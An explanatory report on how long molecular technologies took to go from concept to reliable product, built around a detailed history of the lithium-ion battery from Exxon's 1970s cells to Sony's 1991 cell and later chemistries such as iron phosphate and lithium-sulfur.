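# How long molecular technologies took to get from design to working product

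## What is being timed, and how

New batteries, drugs, catalysts and solar cells often take decades to get from an idea to something people can rely on, and the number depends a good deal on where one starts counting. *LixCoO2* (Brant, 2014) gives three dates for lithium cobalt oxide, the material of the positive electrode in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries: a 1958 paper on its magnetism, a 1980 paper from John Goodenough's group that identified it as a battery electrode, and a battery on sale from Sony in 1991. Its development took 33 years counting from the first paper, or 11 counting from the second. The longer figure includes 22 years in which, as far as the record shows, nobody was trying to make a battery out of it.

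The case histories ask how much of each delay came from people not knowing what to build, and how much from building it, paying for it, testing it and waiting to see whether it would last. Answering that requires dates that mean the same thing for every technology. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found no agreed definitions of invention, market introduction and widespread use, so they made their own. They measure from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number of units in use reaches a fifth of its peak. This gives a third figure for the lithium-ion battery, 27 years, from 1979 to 2006.

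Studies of medical research also differ in what they time. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of the lag between research and treatment. Three research teams had arrived at 17 years, but each had timed a different stretch of the process. Another team traced highly cited treatments back to the first publication describing them and found an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the cases) of 221 years. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, acknowledge that any choice of starting point is partly arbitrary and has a major effect on the total. Their remedy is to measure only between events that have a clear date, matter to the story, and appear in ordinary records.

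### Four milestones and a dormant period

This report uses the same four events for every case. The *concept* is the first written statement of the idea behind the later device. The *demonstration* is the first working example in a laboratory, however fragile. A *useful device* does a job someone wants done, beyond showing that the principle works. A *reliable product* is on sale, approved or in routine use, and lasts for its stated lifetime.

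Every device builds on earlier science, so the concept has to mean the idea for the device itself. Gross and colleagues start timing silicon solar cells in 1954, when Bell Laboratories made one, although physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Starting with selenium would add about 75 years, most of which had nothing to do with building silicon cells. Timing also requires distinguishing a demonstration from a useful device. Goodenough (2019), in *The Pathway to Discovering Practical Cathode Materials for the Rechargeable Li+-ion Battery*, describes a rechargeable sodium–sulfur battery that two researchers at Ford assembled in the 1960s. It worked, but it was commercially impractical because it had to run above 300°C.

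Work on one stage usually continues after the next begins. Hanney and colleagues, for example, timed a British study of aneurysm screening that ran from 1984 to 1991. The trial that followed it started in 1989, so they counted five years for that stage of the work, from 1984 to 1989, instead of seven. Counting from one milestone to the next in this way keeps the intervals from overlapping, so they add up to the total.

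None of the four milestones matches the 1958 paper on lithium cobalt oxide. A compound's *dormant period*, the years between its first synthesis and the recognition of the use that made it important, needs a separate column. Cheetham, Seshadri and Wudl (2022), in *Chemical Synthesis and Materials Discovery*, think that most breakthroughs in materials began with a compound that had a dormant period. Researchers first identified titanium niobium oxide in the early 1950s while looking for materials for the nuclear industry, but almost 60 years passed before anyone saw that it could serve as a fast-charging battery electrode. The dormant period is easy to overlook. For example, the Japan Prize account of the lithium-ion battery dates the "discovery" of lithium cobalt oxide to 1979, two decades after chemists had made it and worked out its structure.

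During dormancy, no project is running late. A cleverer chemist might have ended it sooner in cases where the compound and the need were both known and nobody had connected them. In other cases, the theory did not exist yet. Crystallographers knew the structure of bismuth telluride in 1939, but physicists did not show until 2009 that it was a topological insulator, a solid that insulates inside and conducts on its surface. Until the 2000s, nobody had worked out that bismuth telluride might belong to such a class, so a chemist searching the catalogue in 1950 would not have known to look for this property.

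Scientific papers lie dormant too. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined 389 physics papers that had gone almost unnoticed for years before other scientists began to cite them. Patents cited 62 of these, and the first patent citation came between 1 and 29 years after publication, with an average of 13.7 years. A dormant period can end abruptly. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) ranks families of compounds by how sharply the yearly count of new members jumped, and the top twenty include lithium-ion electrode materials and several families of magnets. The dates in such counts are slightly uncertain because the year a material first appears in print may not be the year someone first made it, as *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) acknowledges.

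### What makes a design theory-guided

A design is theory-guided when someone used an understanding of why materials behave as they do to choose a structure before testing it. Goodenough's choice of electrode is a clear example. He wanted a high voltage, which requires a metal whose electrons have much lower energies than lithium's. He knew from years of work on oxides that chromium, cobalt and nickel qualified, so his group had only three metals to consider.

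In screening, by contrast, researchers make many candidates, measure them all and keep the best. Cheetham and colleagues mention that chemists used 9,600 miniature reactions to optimise a set of porous crystals for capturing carbon dioxide. *Materials Informatics* (2026) uses the common label "Edisonian" for the older, slower form of screening, trial and error by hand. Accidental discovery is rarer than its reputation suggests. The standard example is Teflon, which Roy Plunkett of DuPont discovered in the 1930s. A cylinder of refrigerant ingredient had lost pressure but no weight, and when he cut it open he found a white, waxy solid.

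These categories overlap. Cheetham and colleagues reasonably class lithium cobalt oxide as reuse, because the compound already existed, but it was also a theory-guided choice, because Goodenough had reasons to expect it to work. Where a compound came from is a separate question from how it was chosen. Even the 9,600 reactions were limited to a family of crystals that chemists had chosen in advance. The workable test is how far reasoning had narrowed the options before the first experiment.

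### Design intelligence and the other ways to save time

*Design intelligence* here means the ability to predict, from information already available, which structure will work, how to make it and how it will fail. People can be good at one of these and poor at the others. Goodenough's work on energy levels suggested using nickel as well as cobalt, and both gave close to 4 volts, but the nickel compound was hard to make properly because some nickel always ended up in the layers meant for lithium. Cheetham and colleagues note that modern calculations can also identify compounds that should be stable but usually don't show how to make them.

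The phrase "from information already available" in that definition excludes facts that nobody could have known without a new measurement, such as how a new coating behaves after ten years in the sun, unless known physics was enough to predict them. The *design-limited time* is the part of a delay that correct prediction from existing information would have removed.

Plenty of other things shorten a delay, and a case history that credits them to cleverness will mislead.

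- More labour lets more groups try more candidates at once, with no one any better at guessing which will succeed.
- Faster experiments help even a poor guesser. In *Materials Discovery in Combinatorial and High-throughput Synthesis and Processing* (2025), researchers argue that discovery speeds up markedly when a measurement comes back within an hour or a day, and that slower feedback becomes a bottleneck.
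- Money seems to matter a good deal. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, reports that promising laboratory findings were about three times as likely to reach human experiments when industry had supported the work, and ten times as likely when industry scientists were among the authors. Companies may of course have backed the better ideas.
- Lighter regulation can remove years at a stroke. European rules restricted the burning of natural gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Efficient gas turbines, which manufacturers were selling in Japan and France by 1970, came into commercial use in Britain in 1990 and were widespread there by 1995, in Gross and colleagues' chronology. No prediction about turbines would have recovered those 15 years.

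In practice, prediction and experimental work improve together. The US Materials Genome Initiative, launched in 2011 to halve the time from discovery to market, combined computation, shared databases and faster experiments. Better prediction also saves labour because fewer candidates need testing, and faster experiments supply data for making predictions. Separating their effects therefore requires asking, for each interval, which years the researchers could have skipped if they had been given the right answer at the start. That answer must be one they could have derived from what was then known.

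### How the cases were chosen, and what they leave out

The cases come from batteries, catalysts, drugs, molecular motors, DNA structures and solar cells. Each has an idea that can be dated and a trail of published papers, and in most of them somebody reasoned from theory to a structure before making it. Some are included for contrast, such as molecular motors, where most end dates are still open, and the perovskite solar cell, which began with a compound that a chemist had made out of curiosity.

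This is not a random sample, so averages over it would mean very little. Cheetham and colleagues find that very few major breakthroughs in materials came from design principles, so theory-guided cases are unusual. They are also famous, which is partly why they are well documented. Gross and colleagues chose their 13 technologies on similar grounds and say that they left out the failures.

Many technologies fail. Ioannidis describes a study that worked forwards from 101 papers, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major medical application. By 2003 researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable result. When Ioannidis wrote, five were in licensed use and one was in wide use. A history of that one treatment would give an accurate chronology but a very poor idea of the odds. *History of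 the lithium-ion battery* counts four failed rechargeable designs with electrodes of lithium metal. It is hard to say how leaving out such failures affects an estimate of design-limited time. Better prediction might have rescued the ideas that failed because nobody found the right structure, but where there was no right structure to find, it would only have spared people the effort.

Unfinished cases bias the results more predictably, by making development look faster. Suppose three projects start in 1990 and take 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2020, the average for the finished projects is 15 years, but the true mean for all three is just under 27. The 24-year median that *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* quotes for medical discoveries has this bias because it covers only the ones that succeeded. Gross and colleagues had a subtler version of the problem. Where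 sales were still growing, they had to use the current number of units as the peak, which makes the endpoint earlier and recent technologies look faster than they may turn out to be.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1975 that people who learn how an event turned out come to see that outcome, in hindsight, as more or less inevitable. He called this "creeping determinism", according to PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary on an American patient-safety website. The effect can be sizeable. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome put its probability at about 59%, and at 49% when then asked to answer as if they did not know it.

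Fischhoff's finding is less solid than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat his study, two of which failed. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as *less* foreseeable and less inevitable once they had happened, but their memory of what they had expected did shift towards the outcome. That shift is the worrying part for the history of technology, because so much of it rests on inventors' recollections. Goodenough, for example, gave his account, which he calls a personal narrative, some four decades after the events. Papers and patents from the time are better evidence where they exist.

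Theorists predicted a stable cage of 60 carbon atoms in 1970. In 1984 a group at Exxon recorded a series of carbon clusters, with the signal for 60 atoms about 20% stronger than its neighbours, and saw nothing special in it. A year later Curl, Kroto, Smalley and their co-workers recognised the molecule, and a Nobel Prize followed. The 1970 papers show that the molecule could be predicted 15 years before it was recognised, but not that a reader at the time could have told this prediction apart from all the predictions that came to nothing.

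### The chemistry and physics the cases share

A *molecule* is a group of atoms held together by chemical bonds in a definite arrangement. Most drugs are molecules, and so are molecular motors. In a *crystal*, the atoms repeat in a regular pattern through the whole solid. Lithium cobalt oxide is a crystal in which sheets of cobalt and oxygen alternate with layers of lithium. Lithium ions (lithium atoms that have lost an electron) move out from between the sheets when the battery charges and back in when it discharges.

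Chemists are better at planning how to make molecules than how to make inorganic crystals. Cheetham and colleagues explain that carbon and its lighter neighbours follow bonding rules that carry over from one compound to the next, so a chemist can build a molecule step by step. Computers have helped with this planning since the 1960s. Inorganic crystals can contain elements from across the periodic table and usually form the most stable arrangement, which may not be the one the chemist wanted.

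All of these atoms are in constant random movement, called *thermal motion*. At room temperature a water molecule moves at roughly 600 metres a second but collides with another almost immediately. The typical thermal energy is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules). Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 350 kilojoules per mole, so these bonds survive thermal motion, but the weaker attractions between molecules often do not. Every part of a machine a few billionths of a metre across shakes all the time, and the machine cannot coast as a flywheel does.

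Reactions happen when thermal motion happens to carry molecules over an energy barrier. A *catalyst* speeds up a reaction, without being used up, by opening a route with a lower barrier. The rate *k* follows, to a good approximation,

*k* = *A* e^(−*E*/*RT*)

where *E* is the height of the barrier, *T* the absolute temperature, *R* a constant and *A* a factor for how often the molecules try. Because *E* sits in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by 5.7 kilojoules per mole makes the reaction ten times faster. That is less than 2% of the energy of one carbon–carbon bond, so a designer whose calculation of the barrier is out by that little will be wrong about the speed by a factor of ten.

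A *protein* is a long chain of small units, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Nearly all enzymes, the catalysts of living cells, are proteins. Many drugs are small molecules that lodge in a pocket of a protein and stop it from working.

In *self-assembly*, thermal motion makes parts in a solution collide at random. They separate where they fit badly and stay together where they fit well. In the early 1990s chemists made porous silica using moulds of soap-like molecules that gather into regular patterns this way, and strands of DNA pair up on the same principle. The designer chooses the parts and the conditions but does not put the parts together, and some of them generally end up in arrangements that nobody planned.

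## Lithium-ion batteries from the first concept to the 1991 cell

A battery has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, which lets ions through but not electrons. When a lithium battery discharges, lithium ions cross the electrolyte from the negative electrode (the *anode*) to the positive one (the *cathode*). The electrons travel between the electrodes through an external wire, where they can power a motor or a telephone. Charging moves both the ions and the electrons back to the anode.

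In many batteries the ions make or break chemical bonds when they arrive at an electrode. *Intercalation*, which Monroe (2020), in *Building a better battery*, describes as a gentler approach, means that the ions slip between the layers of a solid whose structure hardly changes. The first battery of this kind had an anode of lithium metal and a cathode of titanium disulfide, a crystal whose sheets hold together only weakly. Its reaction is

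Li + TiS₂ ⇌ LiTiS₂

As the cell discharges, a lithium atom gives up an electron at the anode. The lithium ion crosses the electrolyte and settles between two sheets of the cathode crystal, while the electron reaches the same crystal through the wire. According to Whittingham's 2019 Nobel lecture, *The Origins of the Lithium Battery*, the crystal expands by less than 10% and returns to its original form when the lithium leaves.

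Only one electrode in that cell is a host for lithium. In a *lithium-ion* battery both are, and the ions move back and forth between them without ever forming lithium metal. With cobalt oxide and carbon as the hosts, charging runs from left to right:

LiCoO₂ + C₆ ⇌ Li₁₋ₓCoO₂ + LiₓC₆

where *x* is the fraction of the lithium that has moved. Getting from the first reaction to a product that ran on the second took 19 years.

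Lithium was attractive because it allowed higher voltages. Water starts to split into hydrogen and oxygen at 1.23 volts, which in practice limits batteries with water-based electrolytes to about 1.5 volts per cell. Lithium cells use organic solvents that can withstand 4 volts or more. Energy is charge multiplied by voltage, so the same charge then carries more than twice the energy. Disposable lithium batteries already existed in the 1970s, and the problem was to make a rechargeable one.

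### Exxon and the lithium-metal cells

Stanley Whittingham joined Exxon's research laboratory in 1972, free "to work on anything energy-related, provided it was not petroleum or chemicals", he told Inside Climate News (*Nobel Prize in Chemistry Honors 3 Who Enabled a ‘Fossil Fuel-Free World’*). His group was studying superconductors, in particular the effects of putting other substances between the layers of metal disulfides. Whittingham found that crystals of tantalum disulfide took up potassium from a potassium hydroxide solution and that the reaction released a good deal of energy, which suggested that such crystals could store energy. He preferred titanium disulfide because it was the lightest of these disulfides and conducted electricity like a metal. It could also take up lithium all the way to LiTiS₂ without a phase change, which would have consumed energy.

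Six months after Exxon hired him, he had shown that lithium could move in and out of titanium disulfide. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019), he then presented the project at Exxon's headquarters in a meeting that lasted about fifteen minutes, and the managers quickly decided to develop a commercial battery.

The idea of inserting lithium into a crystal came from outside battery research. Whittingham recalls that in 1972 battery scientists did not recognise insertion. They wrote the reaction of lithium with vanadium oxide as though it produced two new compounds, when the lithium was entering the crystal. Solid-state chemists had the concepts, and they already had layered compounds from the search for superconductors, which probably explains why this first step took only months.

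Exxon brought its battery to market in 1977 and showed larger cells, six inches by four by one, at an electric vehicle show in Chicago that year. Some of the small ones lasted for decades. Whittingham kept a paperweight in his office with a clock, a solar cell and a battery from 1977, and it was still running in 2019, though a clock needs very little power. When Rutgers University tested several cells of that age in 2015, they had more than half their original capacity.

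Heavier use exposed a fault in the anode. Lithium metal dissolves as the cell discharges and plates back onto the anode unevenly as it charges. Over many cycles it grows branching needles called *dendrites*. Some lose contact with the anode, so their lithium no longer stores anything. Others grow across the electrolyte to the cathode and short-circuit the cell, which can start a fire. This is strictly a *failure in use*, because a new cell has no dendrites and passes its first tests. Exxon replaced the pure lithium with a lithium–aluminium alloy, which was safer but shortened the cycle life. Titanium disulfide was also expensive and gave off toxic hydrogen sulfide on contact with moisture. Exxon eventually gave up the project.

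The Exxon battery was the first of four lithium-metal batteries that reached the market and then failed. Moli Energy in Vancouver made the second with molybdenum disulfide from ore mined in British Columbia, and had to recall its cells in 1989. The third, which had a vanadium oxide cathode, also failed because of safety problems. The fourth had a manganese dioxide cathode and a built-in safety system, but it needed several hours to charge for the anode to last, and it failed commercially.

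These four products had four different cathodes but, apart from Exxon's switch to an alloy, the same lithium metal anode. In hindsight, the companies were varying the wrong electrode. But every substitute for lithium metal adds atoms that store no charge. Whittingham notes that it takes 72 grams of carbon to hold 7 grams of lithium. The added weight removed much of the reason for using lithium, and most of the field did not accept that loss until the Moli recall, only two years before Sony's cell went on sale.

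### An oxide that carried its own lithium

After moving to Oxford in 1976, John Goodenough first worked on a methanol fuel cell and on splitting water with sunlight, but neither gave a practical device. His argument for an oxide cathode began with the need for a safer anode than lithium metal. Any such anode would hold its lithium more tightly than the metal does, which would lower the cell's voltage. A titanium disulfide cathode gave only about 2.4 volts against lithium metal, and Goodenough had concluded that no layered sulfide would do better. Losing half a volt takes about a fifth off the voltage of a 2.4-volt cell but only an eighth off that of a 4-volt one. He reckoned that a lithium battery with a sulfide cathode and a safe anode could not compete with nickel–metal hydride.

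The sheets in titanium disulfide attract each other slightly, so the crystal holds together without lithium, but sheets of metal oxide repel each other and need lithium between them. In 1978 an Oxford undergraduate's thesis on these lithium-filled oxides reminded Goodenough of work he had done on a nickel version in the 1950s. He decided to start with the crystal full of lithium and find out how much could be removed. Koichi Mizushima, a physicist newly arrived from Tokyo, and the chemist Philip Wiseman found they could remove over half of the lithium reversibly.

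Ned Godshall and his colleagues at Stanford arrived at lithium cobalt oxide independently at about the same time. Their result is evidence that by 1979 the idea could be found by the few people who knew both oxides and lithium cells, and it does not depend on anyone's memory of his own reasoning.

In its 1980 paper, the Oxford group was too optimistic in believing that the lithium content could go up and down reversibly between 100% and about 7%. Cheetham and colleagues explain that repeated charging beyond the halfway point drives oxygen out of the crystal. The electrons that cobalt gives up during charging overlap in energy with those of oxygen, so past a certain point the oxygen starts to lose electrons too. Almost all the lithium will come out, according to Oxford's Periodic Magazine, but removing more than half degrades the cathode over repeated cycles, so a single charge would not have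 revealed the problem.

The practical capacity is therefore about 140 milliamp-hours per gram, roughly half the capacity calculated from the chemical formula. Arumugam Manthiram and co-workers explained why in 2001, ten years after the battery went on sale. The mistake seems not to have delayed anyone, because half the lithium at 4 volts was still enough for a good battery and a charger can stop at the right voltage.

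No battery company in Britain, the rest of Europe or the United States wanted to license the patent. Goodenough says they "could not imagine starting with a discharged battery". The cathode was made with lithium already inside, which would make it possible to do without lithium metal but meant that the cell was discharged when it left the factory. According to IYCr2014, a website for the International Year of Crystallography, this cathode was the first positive electrode to act as the battery's source of lithium, which is why most portable devices need charging when new. Whittingham points out that Exxon could also build cells with lithium already in the titanium disulfide, so the principle was not entirely new.

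### Yoshino's search for an anode

Akira Yoshino of the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei worked on the opposite electrode, the anode. In 1981 he began work on polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity, which Hideki Shirakawa had learned to make as a film. Yoshino's Nobel lecture, *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery* (2019), describes the theory behind this choice. Carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds share some of their electrons along the whole chain, so a voltage can add or remove electrons. Most researchers wanted polyacetylene for the cathode, but Yoshino tried it as an anode to replace lithium metal, whose instability he thought kept rechargeable batteries off the market.

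Yoshino's polyacetylene anode worked well when he tested it by itself, but he had no suitable cathode for a complete battery. He lists 15 cathode materials available in the early 1980s. None contained lithium, because their designers had assumed that a lithium-metal anode would supply it. A cell with a polyacetylene anode and a titanium disulfide cathode therefore had no lithium to move between the electrodes.

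Yoshino was stuck for months. On the last working day of 1982, he was clearing his office and used a free afternoon to read some papers he had been putting off. One was the Oxford group's 1980 paper, in which, he says, the group reported that it had not found a suitable anode. He immediately wrote down the reaction between their cathode and his anode, and a test-tube cell made early in 1983 worked.

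Others had already reached several of the same ideas. The Japan Prize account of Yoshino's work lists a 1975 report that graphite absorbs lithium, patent filings from 1980 and 1981 on anodes of polyacetylene and of graphite, and a 1980 proposal for a battery with two hosts and no lithium metal. Someone who had read all of this in 1981 could have sketched the battery Sony sold ten years later, but the sketch would have lacked many details, including which carbon to use and what to dissolve the lithium salt in.

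Polyacetylene proved unsuitable as an anode. It deteriorated in heat, and its density was only 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre, so a battery made with it was light but nearly as bulky as a lead–acid battery of the same capacity. Chemists could have identified both faults without building a battery. Density is easy to measure, and Cheetham and colleagues note that work going back to the 1950s and earlier had already shown polyacetylene to be very unstable. Still, the polyacetylene anode led Yoshino to look for a cathode containing lithium, and his two years of work with it gave him the right cell design.

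Carbon has the same alternating bonds and is nearly twice as dense. Yoshino's team collected carbon samples from manufacturers and in 1984 found that none worked. Research stopped until help came from a fibre laboratory in another division of the company. The laboratory, in the south of Japan, was growing carbon fibres a few thousandths of a millimetre thick from hydrocarbon vapour at 1,000°C, for purposes unrelated to batteries. The fibres had the right degree of crystallinity to take up and release lithium. In 1985 Yoshino filed the patent on combining carbon with lithium cobalt oxide.

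Goodenough gave a different account in his lecture. He said that Rachid Yazami and Philippe Touzain reported in 1982 that graphite would take up lithium without forming dendrites, and that Yoshino soon saw it would suit the Oxford cathode. Leaving out the polyacetylene and the failed search makes the development look like a simple matter of putting two known parts together. Yoshino, unlike Goodenough, was there, and the 1983 patent on the polyacetylene cell supports Yoshino's order of events.

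Yoshino's team next had to find out whether the battery was safe to sell. No official test existed, so they put together more than ten from those used on similar products. They also needed somewhere to carry them out. They considered a riverbank near the laboratory but doubted they could get a permit. Asahi Kasei's explosives division lent them its testing ground in the mountains. There they dropped a steel weight on the new cell, which showed no sign of danger an hour later. In the same test, a lithium-metal battery burned fiercely after 20 seconds. Yoshino says the result guaranteed that the project could continue.

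The team already had theoretical reasons to think that removing the lithium metal would make the cell safer, but they could not predict how much safer. They also had to protect the cell against internal faults. The Japan Prize account credits Yoshino with placing a thin, porous polyethylene membrane between the electrodes to let lithium ions through. If the cell overheats, the membrane melts, the pores close and the current stops. The material carrying current from the cathode had to withstand the cathode's high voltage, so he used aluminium foil.

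Sony, which had to manufacture the cells in quantity, already had useful experience making fine metal-oxide powders of uniform size and coating magnetic tape. A battery electrode is much like the tape, a thin layer of powder on a long strip. Sony's first cells went on sale in 1991, for compact video cameras.

### The protective layer on graphite

Sony's first cell used a *soft carbon* made from coke, in which the layers are only partly ordered, rather than Yoshino's fibre or graphite. Graphite was difficult to use with the solvent of the time, usually propylene carbonate, although it looked like the obvious choice because it is the most ordered form.

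A charging anode is so rich in electrons that it breaks down the solvent next to it. The products form a film on the surface, called the *solid–electrolyte interphase*. A good film lets lithium ions through but blocks electrons and solvent molecules, so the breakdown stops once the surface is covered. Propylene carbonate molecules, however, enter graphite along with the lithium and push its layers apart. The film cracks and exposes fresh graphite to the solvent, so the reaction keeps consuming both. Coke avoids this damage because its disordered structure leaves solvent molecules less room to enter.

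Ethylene carbonate forms a good film on graphite. Its molecule is the same as propylene carbonate's except that it lacks one methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens. In October 1989, Jeff Dahn and two colleagues at Moli Energy submitted a paper showing that graphite can take up and release lithium reversibly when the electrolyte contains ethylene carbonate. Researchers may have overlooked it partly because it is solid at room temperature, so battery makers have to mix it with other solvents.

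Nobody predicted this, because side reactions normally ruin a battery and a difference of one methyl group looks trivial. Even a rule about the number of methyl groups would not have been enough. Watanabe, Yamada and colleagues point to two forms of butylene carbonate that contain the same atoms in different spatial arrangements, only one of which forms a protective film.

*Revisiting the Ethylene Carbonate–Propylene Carbonate Mystery with Operando Characterization* (2022) describes the cause as still debated for lack of experimental evidence. *Explaining the EC–PC disparity in Li-ion batteries* (2024) offers a new explanation based on physical properties, in which lithium ions and their attached solvent enter the graphite more slowly with ethylene carbonate in the first moments, before the film has formed. Since the question was still open in 2022, a theorist probably could not have settled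 it in 1980. An experimenter who patiently tried one solvent after another on graphite might well have found one that worked without understanding why.

The 2022 paper also claims that the popularity of propylene carbonate held back lithium-ion batteries by many years. That is plausible for graphite but harder to show for the first product, which used propylene carbonate successfully with coke. The claim would be stronger if the solvent caused Yoshino's carbons to fail in 1984. He gives no reason for their failure, but it is reasonable to suspect the solvent because his 1985 design used propylene carbonate.

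Sony's first cells stored 80 watt-hours per kilogram. The second generation reached 120 with *hard carbon*, a more disordered form that holds more lithium, and the third reached 155 with graphite and ethylene carbonate. Changes to the anode and electrolyte thus accounted for much of the near doubling in stored energy per kilogram after the battery went on sale. Graphite also suited customers because many mobile phones needed at least 3 volts, and graphite cells deliver more of their charge above that level than hard-carbon cells do. Yoshino adds that when phone makers moved to 3-volt chips, one lithium-ion cell could replace three nickel–metal hydride cells.

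### The dates

Whittingham dates the concept of the rechargeable intercalation battery to 1972, though his journal papers on it appeared in 1976. A demonstration followed within about a year of the concept. Exxon's 1977 cell counts as a useful device because it powered clocks, and Sony's 1991 cell counts as the reliable product.

Sony used neither Exxon's cathode nor its anode, so the count could arguably start around 1978, when Michel Armand proposed a cell with two host electrodes and no lithium metal. That would make the delay about 13 years. Yoshino's 1983 cell was the first to pair a host anode with the cobalt oxide cathode. The table uses the longer count. The causes of that delay overlap in places, and how many of the years better prediction could have removed is a separate calculation.

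| Interval | Length | What ended it | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | about 1 year | Lithium goes into titanium disulfide and comes out again | Very little; the layered crystals were already in the laboratory |
| 1973–77 | 4 years | Exxon's battery reaches the market | Cell engineering |
| 1977–80 | 3 years | Oxford paper on lithium cobalt oxide | A cathode with voltage to spare, and someone who knew oxides turning to batteries |
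| 1980–83 | 3 years | Yoshino's polyacetylene cell | Someone to connect the new cathode with an anode free of lithium metal |
| 1983–85 | 2 years | Patent on carbon with lithium cobalt oxide | A dense, stable carbon that worked, found in another division |
| 1985–91 | 6 years | Sony's cell goes on sale | Safety tests, a safe separator and manufacture at scale |
| After 1991 | several years | Sony's graphite cell, at 155 Wh/kg | Putting an electrolyte that protects graphite into a commercial cell |

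## Later battery chemistries, from iron phosphate to solid electrolytes

After 1991, any new battery had to beat one that was already on sale and still improving. Lithium iron phosphate did, and it now powers millions of cars. Sodium-ion cells are in early production. Lithium–sulfur cells and solid-state cells with lithium metal have worked in laboratories for over 30 years, but neither has reached the ordinary car market.

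| Chemistry | Concept | Demonstration | Useful device | Reliable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate | 1996–97 | 1997 | Cordless tools, about 2006 | The same tools; cars in large numbers from about 2020 |
| Lithium–sulfur | 1962, as a disposable battery | Rechargeable by the late 1980s | Solar-powered drone, 2008 | None in general use |
| Solid electrolyte with lithium metal | 1980s or earlier | Thin films, early 1990s | Heated polymer cells in Paris hire cars, 2011 | None for cars at room temperature |
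| Sodium-ion | About 1980 | 1980s | Small cars, about 2024 | Too recent to judge its lifetime |

### Iron phosphate and its two waits

Iron is cheaper and less toxic than cobalt, but the iron oxides that chemists had tried as cathodes gave too low a voltage. Goodenough's group, by then in Texas, got a higher voltage from iron phosphate. Phosphorus binds the surrounding oxygen so strongly that the oxygen bonds less strongly with the iron, which lowers the energy of the iron's electrons and raises the voltage. *Phospho-olivines as positive-electrode materials for rechargeable lithium batteries* (Padhi, 1997) reported 3.5 volts against lithium metal. The test used a very small current, 0.05 milliamps per square centimetre, and the paper recommended the material for a "low-power" battery.

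Iron phosphate hardly conducts electrons. Its lithium ions also move along parallel channels, so one misplaced atom can block a whole channel. Making the particles smaller helps because diffusion time grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a particle a tenth as wide fills about a hundred times faster. By luck, the crystals also tend to grow as thin plates with the channels running through the short side. To improve electron conduction, Michel Armand (who had proposed the cell with two host electrodes in 1978) and his co-workers coated the particles with carbon around 1999. Within a few years several groups were getting close to the full theoretical capacity of 170 milliamp-hours per gram, and by 2006 the cells were in cordless power tools.

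Chemists had known lithium iron phosphate for decades as the mineral triphylite. IYCr2014's *LiFePO4* cites an X-ray study from 1938. According to Hou, Wang and colleagues, the Japanese company NTT disclosed cathodes of this type in 1996, a year before the Texas paper. By 1996, chemists had therefore known the material for at least 58 years.

The technical delay was therefore short, and the 14 years between iron phosphate's use in power tools and its use in large numbers of cars had other causes. Iron phosphate stores less energy per litre than cobalt or nickel cathodes, and for much of that time few people were buying any electric cars. Chinese subsidies later rewarded long range, which favoured nickel. Iron phosphate recovered when China cut those subsidies and manufacturers began fitting large cells directly into the battery pack, without the casings that had taken up space between them.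 That pack design needed no new material, so better engineering might have produced it sooner.

Patents may also have slowed progress outside China. Goodenough, Padhi and colleagues (1997) filed for a Canadian patent in April 1997, but the patent office did not grant it until August 2006. Hydro-Québec came to own the patent, which has since expired. A patent record can't show which companies the patent deterred. Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Born-Qualified*, estimate that iron phosphate and nickel–manganese–cobalt cathodes together now hold 80% of the battery market.

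### What sulfur promises and what a cell delivers

Each sulfur atom can take up two lithium atoms:

S + 2 Li → Li₂S

Each sulfur atom takes up two electrons. A mole of electrons carries 26.8 amp-hours and a mole of sulfur weighs 32.06 grams, so sulfur's capacity is 2 × 26.8 / 32.06, or 1.67 amp-hours per gram. This is usually given as 1,675 milliamp-hours, 12 times the practical capacity of lithium cobalt oxide. But sulfur delivers only about 2.1 volts, compared with nearly 4 for cobalt oxide, so it stores only a little over six times as much energy per gram. Including the weight of the rest of the cell removes most of that advantage.

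Sulfur is an insulator, so it needs carbon mixed in. The anode needs spare lithium because some of it corrodes, and the electrolyte has to dissolve the intermediate products or the reaction stalls. Here is an illustrative budget for a fairly good prototype:

| For each gram of sulfur | Grams |
|---|---|
| Sulfur | 1.0 |
| Lithium, twice what the reaction needs | 0.9 |
| Carbon and binder | 0.4 |
| Electrolyte, 5 millilitres | 5.5 |
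| Foil, separator and pouch | 0.8 |
| Total | 8.6 |

If the sulfur delivers 1,200 milliamp-hours at 2.1 volts, the cell stores 2.5 watt-hours in 8.6 grams, or about 290 watt-hours per kilogram. A good lithium-ion cell can match that. Reducing the electrolyte to 3 millilitres raises the sulfur cell's figure to about 400, and prototypes range from roughly 300 to 450. Spurgeon and colleagues put the real gain over lithium-ion at about twofold, compared with up to tenfold in early projections.

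The main cause of short life is the *polysulfide shuttle*:

1. As the cell discharges, rings of eight sulfur atoms open and take up lithium, forming chains called polysulfides. The longer chains dissolve in the electrolyte.
2. Some drift across to the lithium anode and react with it, which shortens them. No current flows through the external wire when this happens, so the cell loses the energy.
3. The shortest chains can settle on the anode as solid lithium sulfide, taking sulfur away from the cathode for good.
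4. The others drift back to the cathode, where charging lengthens them again and the cycle repeats.

Part of the charging current therefore drives this loop, and even an idle cell slowly discharges. Using less electrolyte saves weight, but the dissolved chains then thicken the liquid and slow the ions.

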